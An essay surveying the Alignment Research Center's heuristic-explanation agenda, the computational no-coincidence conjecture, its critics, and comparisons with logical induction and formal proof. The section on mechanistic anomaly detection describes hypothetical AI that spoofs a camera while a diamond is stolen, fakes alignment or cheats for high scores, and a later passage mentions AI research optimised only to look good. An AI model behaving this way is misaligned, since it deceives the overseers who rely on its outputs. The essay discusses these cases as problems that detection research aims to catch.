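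However, Gowers applies his principle only to natural statements. Consider the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, except for powers of $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$, which never are. All the numerical evidence for Goldbach's conjecture fits this claim equally well, but nobody believes it. Gowers suggests that a statement is more natural the fewer arbitrary constants it needs. A statement about a trained network has to include all its weights, which may be billions of arbitrary-looking constants. The principle's success in ordinary mathematics is therefore only indirect evidence that it holds for neural networks.

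### A conjecture about circuits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a version of the no-coincidence principle that doesn't depend on anyone's sense of what is natural. It formulated one in 2023, and Eric Neyman published it in 2025 in *A computational no-coincidence principle*.

The conjecture concerns reversible circuits, which never give the same output for two different inputs. Suppose such a circuit $C$ maps $3n$ bits to $3n$ bits. Let $P(C)$ be the property that no input ending in $n$ zeros produces an output ending in $n$ zeros.

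For a circuit that behaves like a random shuffle of all possible inputs, this would be an extraordinary coincidence. There are $2^{2n}$ inputs ending in $n$ zeros, and each has a chance of $2^{-n}$ of producing an output that also ends in $n$ zeros. Under the presumption of independence, the probability that none of them does is

$$\big(1 - 2^{-n}\big)^{2^{2n}} \approx e^{-2^n}.$$

For $n = 20$, about a million of the inputs should produce such an output, and the chance that none does is about one in $10^{455{,}000}$. A random circuit of the kind Neyman describes would have 400 layers of 20 small gates. Fewer than $10^{70{,}000}$ such circuits exist, so nobody should expect even one to have the property by luck.

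Some circuits do have it. One example is the circuit that flips every bit, which turns an input ending in zeros into an output ending in ones. ARC's conjecture is that every circuit with the property has some structure that a short message can point out. More exactly, there is a program $V$, running in polynomial time, that receives a circuit $C$ and a string of advice $\pi$, such that:

1. For every $C$ with the property $P(C)$, some $\pi$ makes $V$ accept, and the length of $\pi$ is at most polynomial in the size of $C$.
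2. For 99% of random reversible circuits, no $\pi$ makes $V$ accept.

$V$ resembles a proof checker, but it may accept circuits that lack the property. Suppose a circuit leaves its first $n$ bits unchanged and scrambles the other $2n$ with no visible pattern. Only $2^n$ settings of the scrambled bits end in $n$ zeros, so the chance that the circuit has the property rises to $1/e$, or about 37%. The unchanged bits are therefore enough reason for $V$ to accept the circuit, although most such circuits lack the property.

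Without this tolerance for error, $V$ would have to reject every circuit that lacks the property, and the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly, this would mean that whenever a puzzle with easily checked solutions has no solution, there is a short, easily checked proof that it has none. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think NP = coNP is false.

ARC made several attempts at choosing the circuits and the property. It first considered ordinary circuits that always output 1. But many natural types of random circuit usually give the same output whatever the input, so a constant output is no coincidence. A verifier could also do well by testing a few random inputs, without any explanation. Testing is much less useful under the final version, because the inputs that show a circuit lacks the property may be very hard to find.

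The introduction to one posting of *A computational no-coincidence principle* describes belief in the conjecture as at least partly "load-bearing" for ARC's overall plan. If the conjecture turned out false for a serious reason, ARC might stop believing that neural networks are explainable in the sense ARC means, and change direction.

### Attempts to settle the conjecture

ARC has proved a simpler case, about triangles in random graphs. Suppose there are three groups of 10,000 points, and each pair of points from different groups is linked with a probability of 1%. The graph will have about a million triangles. If a graph of this kind has far more than ten million, a verifier given a short piece of advice can tell that the graph is unusual, even with time for little more than reading the list of links. The general theorem covers graphs of increasing size. ARC moved on to circuits because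 it thought this setting was too simple to reveal much about explanations in general.

According to the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, ARC also generated small reversible circuits with the property $P$ and found that each had an obvious structure. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the structure could become much harder to describe in large circuits. Many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false.

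The conjecture may not be proved or refuted for a long time. ARC suspects that if it is true, the standard axioms of mathematics can't prove it, since they probably can't rule out that some circuit has the property by chance. A refutation would be difficult too. If NP equalled coNP, a verifier that never made mistakes would exist, and the conjecture would be true. Refuting the conjecture would therefore prove that NP and coNP differ, and so settle the well-known open problem of whether P equals NP.

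This last point comes from *Amplifying the computational no-coincidence conjecture*, whose author leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. The post also tries to show that the conjecture implies a stronger version of itself, in which the verifier wrongly accepts arbitrarily few circuits. The method converts each circuit into a new one and runs the verifier on both. Every circuit that has the property passes both tests. A wrongly accepted circuit becomes another circuit without the property, which the verifier may reject. If each round catches half of the remaining mistakes, ten rounds reduce an error rate of 1% to about 0.001%. But this requires the unproven assumption that the conversion doesn't preserve whatever misled the verifier. The running time may also grow very quickly with the number of rounds. One member of ARC found the stronger version plausible, so the argument didn't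 make them much less confident in the original.

The informal notes *refuting NCP* try several variations but do not refute the principle. They predict that it holds for many compressible systems, for uninteresting reasons, but not in general.

Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, took a step towards neural networks. The calculation for circuits works because a random reversible circuit gives almost independent outputs on different inputs. Many random neural networks do not. Suppose that two inputs to a very wide network are uncorrelated at one layer. With a suitable choice of scale for the weights, their correlation at the next layer is

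$$\frac{\big(\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)]\big)^2}{\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)^2]},$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that each neuron applies and $z$ is a standard normal variable. For ReLU this is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, so the network has already started to treat unrelated inputs alike. After many layers the correlation approaches 1. For tanh, an S-shaped function whose positive and negative values balance, the correlation stays at 0. Using a standard approximation for wide networks, Dunbar and Aaronson showed that different outputs become nearly independent exactly when $\sigma$ is nonlinear and its average is zero. Subtracting about 0.4 from ReLU is enough to achieve this.

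They then proposed a version of the conjecture for random tanh networks with $n$ inputs, each either +1 or −1, and $n$ outputs. The supposed coincidence is that no input makes all the outputs negative, but as stated this is not rare. Each of the $2^n$ inputs makes all $n$ outputs negative with probability $2^{-n}$, so on average one input does. If the outputs are nearly independent, about 37% of networks have no such input, and a verifier can't accept all of these while rejecting 99% of random networks. The problem looks easy to repair by applying the property to only half of the outputs. About $2^{n/2}$ inputs should then make that half all negative, and a network in which none did would again be extraordinary.

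Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether their conjecture is true. If ARC's original conjecture is true and someone finds an accurate verifier, Dunbar and Aaronson would count that as evidence that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure. If the original conjecture is false, they would expect inscrutable circuits to be common, including inside AI models.

### Truths without reasons

One objection is that some mathematical facts may be true without having an explanation. Gödel showed that some true statements have no proof, and that some provable statements have only extremely long proofs. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argues that even simple programs often behave in ways that can't be predicted without running them. A critic in the discussion of ARC's post concluded that most truths about programs have no explanation shorter than checking them directly.

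ARC answered that a reason need not be a proof. For example, up to a given number, primes that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 tend to outnumber those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a good heuristic explanation for this, although in 2025 their only proof assumed strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis.

Hilton, ARC's vice-president of research, also limited the claim to coincidences too great for chance to explain. Ten bits can specify about a thousand statements. If each has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by luck, and nobody should expect reasons for those ten. A reason is required only when the probability of a coincidence is far smaller than $2^{-k}$, where $k$ is the number of bits needed to specify it. This rule replaces Gowers's requirement that the statement be natural.

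ARC has to explain why a network answers correctly on an enormous range of inputs, because that is far too unlikely to be luck, even allowing for all the bits in its weights. The network's answer to one particular question may be luck, so ARC can accept that many small facts about a network have no explanation.

The critic still objected that any system ARC uses to express reasons will have its own version of Gödel's unprovable statement. This may be right about the informal principle. But refuting the conjecture about circuits would require showing that for every possible verifier, there are circuits with the property $P$ that it can't recognise from any short advice, and nobody in the discussion showed this.

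### Whether logic and statistics belong in one theory

Dmitry Vaintrob, a mathematician who spent about three months at ARC, objected instead to its goal of a single formal language for logical proofs and statistical estimates. He accepted that assumptions of independence often work well both in number theory and in models of the real world, but he didn't think this was evidence of a common theory, just as chemists and information theorists both being interested in DNA isn't evidence of a theory that unites their subjects.

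A conversation with Scott Aaronson and some further thought about circuits changed his mind. Suppose a circuit with many inputs and five output bits never outputs 00000. A random function would almost certainly produce 00000 for some input. But the last output bit might depend on only three of the inputs. There are $2^8 = 256$ functions of three bits, so the chance that this bit is always 1, which would rule out 00000, is 1 in 256. That is small but not astronomically small. This explanation is statistical, although it starts from a logical fact about the wiring. Another circuit might always output 0 because it searches for counterexamples to the Riemann hypothesis and there are none, and explaining that circuit requires a theorem. A complete account of why circuits behave in surprising ways would therefore have to include both kinds of reasoning.

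Vaintrob withdrew the claim that combining them was hopeless, but kept several other criticisms. He still thought that examples such as the twin primes were misleading and that ARC had no results exciting enough to show that the approach would be productive. He also expected any sufficiently general version of the no-coincidence principle to fail or be unprovable because of problems in logic and cryptography. He thought that ARC should concentrate on particular systems instead of looking for a universal theory, and that it was already moving in that direction.

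### Scrambled code

Cryptography is mainly a reason to doubt that explanations can be found with little computation. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This method rewrites a program so that nobody with realistic computing power can learn anything from the new code except what it outputs. Someone could use it to hide how a neural network works.

An obfuscated program can still have a short explanation, consisting of the original program and the random choices used to scramble it. A verifier could use these to repeat the scrambling and confirm that the result matches. But someone who has only the scrambled code has no feasible way to find them. Obfuscation therefore shows that no method can efficiently find explanations for every finished network, but it doesn't refute the claim that they exist.

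The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes watching the network during training and recording each new structure as it appears. An ARC researcher suggested in June 2026 that this may amount to finding a short description of the process that produced the network. For example, AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself, without any training examples, so the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine all its weights. These make a very short description, but using it means training AlphaZero again. ARC is considering explanations made of several programs, in which the longer programs take less time to run.

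This is still a rough idea, with no fully understood example. Watching training also requires access from the beginning. Matolcsi suggested that a company might refuse to train a new model because it was still building on an old one that ARC had never watched. He thought this could make the plan fail unless the company agreed to start again.

### Deciding what to explain

Matolcsi's main worry concerned facts a network learns from the world. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training data did. The full reason lies in American political history, which nobody could recover from the weights, so an explanation of the network has to include the pattern as a brute fact. But the explanation is worthless for safety if it can also include, as a brute fact, that the model behaves well whenever someone asks it to. ARC had no clear way to separate the two cases.

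A fixed computation budget also doesn't guarantee that a search for explanations will cover the most important things first. A model may encode the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. The search might use up its budget rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the part of the model that produces plans to deceive people. Some behaviour also depends on things outside the model, such as websites, people and software tools, so the weights alone cannot explain it.

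Matolcsi also doubted that all of mathematics fits the principle. The Hadamard conjecture is that for every multiple of 4 there is a square table with that many rows, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC's researchers had found no simple argument for it. ARC was therefore committed to thinking that either the conjecture was false or everyone had missed a simple explanation.

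At the time, one ARC researcher agreed that no realistic use of the theory could avoid the problem of facts learned from data. In 2026, ARC replied with a different plan. It had been willing to accept some facts about computation without explanation, such as the rule that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns, but it now intends to explain everything in a system that consists only of computation. For instance, it should be possible to calculate how much losing a queen lowers a chess program's chance of winning more accurately than by playing a set of test games. The explanation $\pi$ would describe only a network's important structure, and the estimator would handle the many unimportant details by computing for longer.

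Only facts about the data would then remain unexplained, and ARC would look for the simplest set of them that accounts for the model's performance. One simple fact is that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The claim that the model always behaves well is about as complicated as the model itself, so the method should break it down into simpler facts where possible.

This draws the line more clearly but makes the first stage much harder, as ARC acknowledges. ARC cannot yet explain even the tiny AlgZoo networks, which involve no real-world data. The new plan is at least easier to test, because ARC can't blame facts about the world if it fails on systems that consist only of computation. Matolcsi said he was no longer close enough to the work to judge the update.

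### Good results for the wrong reasons

One way ARC hopes to use explanations is mechanistic anomaly detection, which would identify cases where a model gets a good result in an unusual way. Suppose an AI guards a diamond, and people check on it through a camera. During training, the camera shows the diamond because the diamond is there. Later, the AI might let someone steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The image would look the same, but the explanation for the training cases would no longer apply, so a detector could raise an alarm.

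If this worked, it would deal with models that only pretend to share their developers' aims and models that earn high scores by cheating. But the researcher at the Alignment Research Center admitted that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and could not say how it would work. One difficulty, which Matolcsi had described, is that "The AI wants the camera to show a diamond, and it is very capable" explains the honest case and the theft equally well. Banning all such explanations isn't an option, because people and AI systems often do pursue goals, and an explanation of a complicated world has to be able to mention them.

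ARC treats mechanistic anomaly detection as optional and has mostly set it aside. Its main plan is to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, then train the model until the estimate is low enough. That requires a precise definition of a catastrophe, or more generally of good and bad outcomes. While Matolcsi was at ARC, its researchers often assumed that a weaker but trusted model, given a very long time to think, could judge each action of a stronger one. ARC's researcher called the question of what to align a model to the most neglected part of the plan, and did not expect to test any answer for years. The problem of handling real-world data is in somewhat better shape, because ARC now sees it as a series of limited technical questions.

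## The argument from precedent, premise by premise

ARC's theory of heuristic arguments and logical induction start from the same puzzle, and nobody has turned the older theory into a tool. A sceptic about ARC could build an argument on this:

1. Logical induction solved its formal problem.
2. It yielded no tools.
3. It yielded none because of certain features of the theory.
4. A theory of heuristic arguments shares those features.
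5. So a theory of heuristic arguments will probably stay impractical too.

Nobody seems to have published this argument as a whole. It is a reconstruction from complaints about agent foundations, the usual name for MIRI's kind of theoretical research. One critic thought that studying ideal decisions while ignoring how much computation they require was like designing a vehicle while ignoring drag. The same critic used Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction as an earlier precedent, arguing that people had built neural networks without any help from it and expecting logical induction to be no more useful. Another critic asked for testable predictions about present-day AI systems, and took their persistent absence as a reason to doubt that ideal models are relevant to real ones.

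David Matolcsi, a critic of ARC, raises an objection that doesn't depend on logical induction. In *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), he calls the prospect of a formal language for all heuristic arguments in mathematics "truly frightening", since mathematicians have used such arguments for a very long time and nobody has ever created such a language.

### A partial solution

Garrabrant and colleagues call logical induction "a partial solution" and discuss four problems it leaves open. The two familiar ones are that the algorithm is far too slow to be practical and that nobody can direct it at a chosen question.

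The third problem concerns suppositions that turn out to be impossible. In 1993, a mathematician asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false could have described the peculiar elliptic curves that would have to exist. Once the theorem was proved, any answer was logically valid, because everything follows from a contradiction. The answer about elliptic curves is still clearly better than an arbitrary one. Decision-making may depend on such answers, because a program that takes one of three actions has to reason sensibly about what would happen if it took the others. A logical inductor may well assign reasonable probabilities conditional on an impossible supposition before it is disproved, but no theorem guarantees this.

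The last problem is how to give a new theory credit for explaining old facts. Astronomers knew long before Einstein that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's equations, and general relativity deserved credit for explaining the discrepancy. The hard part was inventing the theory, and a logical inductor gets new theories only by working through a list of every efficient program.

The logical induction criterion itself is also puzzling, because a market that charged a logical inductor's final prices from the first day would fail it, even if someone could compute those prices. One might expect them to be the best prices of all, since they are the ones the inductor settles on in the long run. To see roughly why they fail, suppose the axioms leave a list of sentences completely open, so that every combination of truth values is possible. Each day, a trader adds either the next sentence or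 its negation to a growing combination, choosing whichever makes the combination cheaper, and buys one share in the whole combination. The price at least halves every day, so the trader never spends more than a dollar in total. But there is always a possible world in which every share so far pays out, so the trader's possible winnings have no limit. An ordinary logical inductor would raise the price of whatever this trader kept buying, but fixed prices can't change. Theorists who have discussed this find it odd rather than damning, and a slightly weaker criterion would allow fixed prices.

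So the first premise needs a qualification. Theorists wanted and got a precise criterion that some algorithm can meet and that implies many of the properties they had hoped for. But their list of seventeen desirable properties also included efficiency and the ability to concentrate on a relevant question, and a tool would need both. Logical induction solved the parts of its problem that had least to do with use, so it is a poor example of a theory that succeeded completely and still turned out to be useless.

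### The case for clarification

The second premise is true in the narrow sense of "tool", but defenders of agent foundations object to its implication that somebody tried to make a tool and failed.

The defenders say it is a misunderstanding to think that anyone planned to build an AI out of a logical induction module, a decision theory module and so on. They consider the criterion the important part of logical induction. The algorithm is there to prove that something can meet the criterion, whereas nobody knew whether anything could satisfy the earlier lists of desirable properties. The algorithm's speed doesn't matter for that purpose. The defenders compare this with the formal definition of a mathematical proof, which greatly advanced the understanding of mathematics although few mathematicians write formal proofs.

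Defenders of logical induction also think its criterion gives an exact meaning to the vague worry that an AI system might get permanently stuck in a mistake. A trader can profit from a reasoner forever if and only if the reasoner forever repeats some mistake that an efficient program can spot. Asking whether a system can get permanently stuck therefore becomes asking whether it meets the logical induction criterion. One can ask this even about a system made of neural networks that nobody can read, because the criterion concerns only the system's probabilities. At least one defender expects a well-designed advanced AI to meet the criterion while looking nothing like the 2016 algorithm.

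A more modest version of the defence is that practical systems will come close enough to the criterion for many conclusions about logical inductors to apply to them. Logical inductors are precisely defined, so theorists can use them to check ideas about how an agent with limited computing power should make decisions. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest a similar use in economics and game theory, where models often assume that people know every consequence of what they know. A logical inductor could replace such a person in the model without anyone having to run it.

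This answers the charge of failure well, but the point about getting stuck is weaker than it looks. Any real system runs for a finite time, and the criterion allows bad probabilities for any finite time. A proof that a system never gets stuck forever therefore wouldn't rule out its being stuck the whole time it runs. It also seems that no one has shown that a trained neural network meets the criterion, or said precisely what coming close to it would mean.

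The defence also leaves out some of what the inventors wanted. Garrabrant and colleagues admit that logical inductors "do not give an immediate practical tool", but write that they are particularly interested in tools that would give AI scientists new statistical guarantees. They expected practical systems to use approximations, and thought designers would do better if they could relate these to an ideal algorithm known to behave well. Logical induction has not led to anything comparable to their example, the variational autoencoder, a neural network that generates new data resembling its training data. Its inventors derived the training method in 2013 as an approximation to Bayesian inference, which is usually far too slow to carry out exactly.

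The argument from precedent is weaker if hardly anyone was trying to build a tool, because the absence of one is then little evidence about what happens to people who try, as ARC does.

### Four possible causes

The third premise needs a causal explanation, and there are at least four candidates: logical induction has guarantees only in the limit, its algorithm relies on brute-force search, its inventors never applied it to neural networks, and few people have tried to develop it further.

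The lack of finite guarantees can't be sufficient by itself, because many useful statistical methods have the same weakness. Error bounds or a record of tests make up for it in those methods, but logical induction's algorithm is too slow for anyone to build such a record.

Nobody runs the algorithm because it relies on brute force, but that doesn't explain why nobody has built a useful simplified version. Garrabrant and colleagues stress how flexible their framework is. A market could use simpler traders. It could also hide the prices from them and show them random truth values instead, with each sentence's probability of being true set by its price. Any such market would lose some of the theorems but keep the basic method, in which many small programs look for inconsistencies in a shared set of beliefs, and the beliefs change until none of the programs can profit. The inventors proposed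 an experiment along these lines in 2016, but only loosely related work on language models has followed, and it does not use their algorithm.

Logical induction is distant from neural networks partly because Garrabrant and colleagues chose a different subject. A network is a program, so "this network gives a dangerous answer to more than 1% of these requests" is a sentence of arithmetic once someone specifies the requests and defines "dangerous". A logical inductor would assign that sentence a probability, but it would learn from the network's weights only if one of its infinitely many traders happened to analyse them. The framework can also extend beyond logic. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that some of its basic statements could describe the pixels of a webcam image, so that the market would learn to predict the video and mathematics together, but they left this idea for later work.

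The lack of follow-up is hard to interpret. MIRI concentrated on foundational mathematics only until 2018, and most of the people who continued with logical induction were interested in its theory, which may be why no tool appeared. Researchers also tend to avoid a subject when they can see that it isn't leading anywhere useful, so the lack of follow-up may also be a sign that logical induction wasn't.

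The slowness and the lack of deadlines probably both arise because the criterion covers every efficient trader, however slowly it wins. No amount of effort would have made the 2016 algorithm practical. Too few people have looked to know whether a less general successor could have become practical. The third premise is therefore well supported as a claim about the algorithm but poorly supported as a claim about the whole theory.

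### The same causes at ARC

ARC has pursued two formal targets. In 2022 it wanted a general heuristic estimator, and since 2025 it has mainly wanted to match the accuracy of random sampling using the same amount of computation. The four causes apply to them quite differently.

| Possible cause | General heuristic estimator (2022) | Matching sampling (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantees only in the limit | Not shared, but the desired properties don't limit the error | Not shared: the target limits the average error at every level of cost |
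| Brute-force search | Moved outside the estimator, to whoever finds the arguments | Ruled out if ARC can find explanations at about the cost of training |
| No contact with neural networks | Mostly shared | Not shared, though most results concern random networks |
| Little follow-up effort | Mostly shared | Partly shared; the effort is small but growing |

The six properties from 2022 apply to each individual estimate, so an estimator could not satisfy them by becoming reasonable only at some unspecified later time. But it could have all six and still produce estimates far from the truth. Its user would know that an estimate was reasonable given the arguments supplied, without knowing how much a missing argument might change it. This weakness differs from logical induction's but could be equally inconvenient in practice.

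The estimator doesn't have to search for arguments, but somebody still has to find them. A fast estimator doesn't help the user if finding the arguments takes as long as trying every possibility, and the 2022 theory sets no limit on how long that may take.

The connection between heuristic arguments and neural networks was mostly a hope. Christiano and colleagues worked with prime numbers, pool balls, a cryptographic function and small circuits. They thought circuits would be a step towards more general heuristic arguments, much as propositional logic (the logic of "and", "or" and "not") is a step towards logics that can also express "for all" and "there exists". They also hoped heuristic arguments would help people check reasoning about machine learning, where they expected formal proof to be impossible. By 2025, according to Matolcsi, ARC had given the general formal language lower priority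 to concentrate on what mattered more immediately for neural networks.

A sceptic can therefore fairly argue that the 2022 theory resembles logical induction. It is very general, it has little to do with real AI systems, and the group that proposed it has mostly moved on. It is further behind in one respect, since a logical inductor exists but a general heuristic estimator still does not.

The case is much weaker when applied to the newer target. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) calls this target more concrete than its earlier ones and "more directly tied to useful applications". The summary of *Low probability estimation* suggests that the principle could serve as a formal definition of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work inside, and that this definition would be tied to practical value. The important difference is that the newer target includes running time,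 so an estimator that took longer than the age of the universe would not count as even an impractical solution to ARC's problem.

ARC's target for trained networks includes finding the explanation in about the time that training takes. If ARC fully met that target, it would have something very close to a practical tool, so it could hardly repeat the history of logical induction, whose inventors met their criterion with an algorithm that nobody could use. But requiring practicality makes the problem harder, and ARC could easily never meet the target.

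The target still ignores constant factors, so a method that was always a million times slower than sampling would technically qualify. ARC's theorem about random networks is also a result about a limit, since it holds as the networks become wide. ARC could, however, check the method at a width of 256 neurons, where it worked well on shallow networks and poorly on deeper ones. Nobody could make a comparable check on a logical inductor.

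ARC also shares MIRI's preference for general theories, which may be why logical induction ran into trouble. ARC's principle is meant to hold for every architecture. In the discussion of *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a critic who liked ARC's ideas asked for a less ambitious version that would improve and test the assumptions people make when they analyse particular models, instead of working towards a "universal theory of interpretability". But ARC has one safeguard that logical induction lacked. Christiano wrote in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* that ARC is prepared to give up on any method that doesn't scale as well as training.

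Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations* roughly estimates the effort at one to ten full-time researchers, which is very few for a problem of this size. But *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* acknowledges funding from the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, ARC has opened part of the problem to outsiders through its contest, and Christiano expects ARC to grow rapidly.

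### What one case can show

Suppose for the moment that the two theories were alike in every relevant way. How much should one failure count? Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way of estimating a chance of success from a record of similar cases, for someone with no other information. After $s$ successes in $n$ cases, it gives

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}.$$

The rule gives a probability of success of 1/2 with no cases and 1/3 after one failure, so anyone who gave ARC an even chance of success should become more pessimistic after seeing the history of logical induction. But Christiano puts the chance of achieving ARC's most ambitious goals at only about 10%. The rule gives 1/10 after eight failures in eight cases, and a ninth would lower this to 1/11, or about 9%, so one more failure makes little difference to an estimate as low as his.

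The rule treats all cases as equally relevant, which they are not, and its answer depends on which theories one chooses to count. ARC's own record seems to be better evidence than MIRI's. An early plan, ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, divided the work into three parts:

- formalizing heuristic arguments;
- finding explanations for important behaviours;
- checking whether a particular instance of a behaviour happens because of a given explanation.

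The plan's author thought all three tasks very difficult, but expected significant progress over the following six months and had some intuition about why the formalizing and the checking should be possible. The author considered finding explanations the main technical risk. ARC has since put the general formalization on the back burner and mostly set aside the checking, so it now depends on finding explanations. This is a reason to be careful with ARC's forecasts, including the forecast that a failure may become clear within 6 to 12 months, though it doesn't show that the present plan will fail.

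In Christiano's favour, ARC's plan has become easier to refute. In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, he described ARC's answers as "less ambiguous, more falsifiable" than those of a year earlier. For example, ARC no longer plans to choose which facts about a network are important enough to explain, because it thinks, perhaps wrongly, that a single explanation should cover everything the network has learned.

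The conclusion of the argument also treats practicality as all or nothing. Matolcsi is very pessimistic about the full plan but sees a decent chance that the research will produce some neat practical technique. He compares this with sparse autoencoders, a tool for breaking a network's internal activity into simpler pieces, which came out of more ambitious attempts to understand networks. One of ARC's researchers replied that the best case for the work lay between the full plan and a stray technique, because a formal framework good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks would probably be useful for something even if the present plans for using it are wrong. Logical induction has had no by-product as useful as sparse autoencoders, but it also never involved much work with real networks, which is where such by-products tend to appear.

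### Solomonoff induction and formal proof

Two older theories make better company for logical induction than a single example does, and they point in opposite directions.

Ray Solomonoff published his theory of ideal prediction in 1964. His predictor starts with every computable hypothesis about where its observations come from, gives simpler ones more weight, and shifts weight towards those that predict well. It does at least as well as any computable predictor, apart from a limited amount of error. No algorithm can compute its predictions exactly.

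Garrabrant and colleagues regard this as an encouraging precedent. They point out that it is now common in statistics and machine learning to consult many experts, reward the accurate ones and penalise complexity. Ensemble methods, which combine the predictions of several models, often work very well. They hoped that logical induction would lead to similar methods for reasoning about logic.

These methods do resemble Solomonoff's theory, but that doesn't show that the theory produced them. People who have never heard of an ideal predictor can discover that averaging several forecasts works better than trusting one. Daniel Dewey had looked for practical uses of such theories in real AI systems and found none. More recently, though, researchers have trained language models on the output of random programs, an idea close to Solomonoff's, and this reportedly makes the models better at predicting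 ordinary text. After sixty years, Solomonoff induction is still an ideal, and its practical influence is hard to trace.

Formal proof had a very different history. Gottlob Frege published a formal language for logical proofs in 1879. In 1969 the computer scientist Tony Hoare published rules for proving that a program does what its author intended. In 2009 a team in Australia completed a machine-checked proof for seL4, a small kernel (the part of an operating system that controls everything else). Hoare's idea eventually proved practical, although it would have seemed impractical after ten years to anyone who judged it by the number of large programs it had made safe.

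Formal proof differs from the other two theories in the kind of result it gives. A proof about a program holds for that program today, and although it may be very hard to find, it is easy to check. Solomonoff induction and logical induction don't separate a hard search from an easy check, because the ideal reasoner has to do everything itself. Heuristic arguments resemble proofs in this respect. Somebody finds an argument, however much work that takes, and a fast program works out what follows from it. Christiano and colleagues had this parallel in mind, and hoped that formalizing heuristic arguments could open up new areas of work comparable to those formal proof had opened up.

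The order of events makes the parallel less comforting. Frege's 1879 rules made it mechanical to check whether a proof was valid, and all the later work built on this. The equivalent for heuristic arguments would be a general estimator, which nobody has, so ARC's 2022 theory is at an earlier stage than the theory of proof was in 1879.

Another difference is what people want to prove things about. Program verification works, despite the limits that Turing and Gödel discovered, because programmers usually have a reason to believe that their code is correct, and a proof can follow that reason. They can also rewrite code that is too awkward to verify. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* argues in ARC's defence that people get far with logic despite its known limits, and that many problems that are impossibly hard in general are manageable in realistic cases. But training produces a neural network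 without anybody having a reason in mind for each part, and ARC is still trying to find out whether networks are one of the manageable cases.

### What AI labour changes

Formal verification has been rare because finding proofs takes so much work. Verifying seL4, for example, took about 20 person-years. But AI can now find very difficult proofs that a computer can check.

With AI, proofs about software could also take much less work, though some would remain. The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code meets a detailed specification, but people had to decide what to put in that specification.

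AI labour suits this kind of problem because the proof checker already exists. An AI system can try one proof after another, and the checker rejects the invalid ones, so nobody has to trust the system or read every line. How much AI labour can help ARC depends largely on which of its problems have something that works like a proof checker.

Several of ARC's questions are precisely stated mathematical ones, such as how quickly the error of cumulant propagation grows with a network's depth. AI systems have become very good at such questions, and a computer can check their proofs. It is also easy to measure the accuracy of an estimate for a small network by running the network billions of times and comparing the results. Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that language models can increasingly automate ARC's technical work. He was hiring someone to build better tools for this, obtain access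 to models and computing power, and automate ARC's research as quickly as possible.

Other parts have no checker. An accuracy score doesn't show whether a method is mechanistic, and ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic" that a program could apply. For the deeper networks in ARC's contest, entrants who used AI systems to pursue the best score mostly found better ways of sampling. More labour of this kind would probably improve sampling further, but to get an explanation, somebody has to say what would count as one.

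AI makes it easy to produce claims of a solution, but people still have to decide which of them answer ARC's question. For example, a contest participant commented on Christiano's announcement with an AI-written summary of software that supposedly works out the accuracy of ARC's 432-parameter AlgZoo network directly from its weights, which is what ARC had asked for. The summary lists 0.953019 as both the derived accuracy and the accuracy measured by sampling. An accuracy measured on a million random inputs is typically off by about 0.0002, so even a perfect derivation would match all six decimals only about once in 500 attempts. Unless the sample was very large, it is more likely that the software sorted the errors in a sample into categories and then added them up again. The code was private, so readers could not check.

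ARC most wants to estimate the probability of catastrophes that are too rare to show up in testing, so nobody can test whether those estimates are right. One could check an estimator on more common events and then trust it on the rare ones, but that assumes the unseen cases resemble the seen ones. ARC's working rule forbids this assumption inside an estimator, so it would be awkward to need it in order to trust one. The alternative is a theorem about the estimator's errors on trained networks. AI might well be able to prove such a theorem, but first somebody has to find a true one and state it.

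Someone also has to specify what the estimator should estimate. The Alignment Research Center's 2026 plan calls for a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, by how good they are. The function may be slow and impractical. Writing it down means deciding what people want from AI, and a proof checker can't verify that the decision is right.

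Cheap AI labour would also help to test the third premise. If few people have developed logical induction because the work is tedious and the prospects are poor, AI systems could now try the experiment from 2016 and many variations on it. A useful result would show that neglect had been an important cause of the earlier lack of results. If a serious effort still produced nothing, that would be some evidence that the theory is at fault.

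The forecast for ARC also depends on timing. Formal proof had well over a century to become useful, whereas ARC wants its methods to be ready before AI systems are broadly superhuman. AI labour speeds up ARC's research but also brings that date closer. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects that if existing safety methods break down, people will probably be able to gain months or years to find new ones, but not decades. He thinks that by then AI systems may be doing a great deal of work while their conceptual research is still "slop", optimised to look good in the short term. People might also struggle to understand an AI's solution to an unfamiliar problem quickly enough to rely on it. He therefore wants to do the conceptual work now, while AI handles more of the technical work. He was already planning to automate much of ARC's research when he gave it a 10% chance, so that figure presumably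 includes the help he expects from AI.
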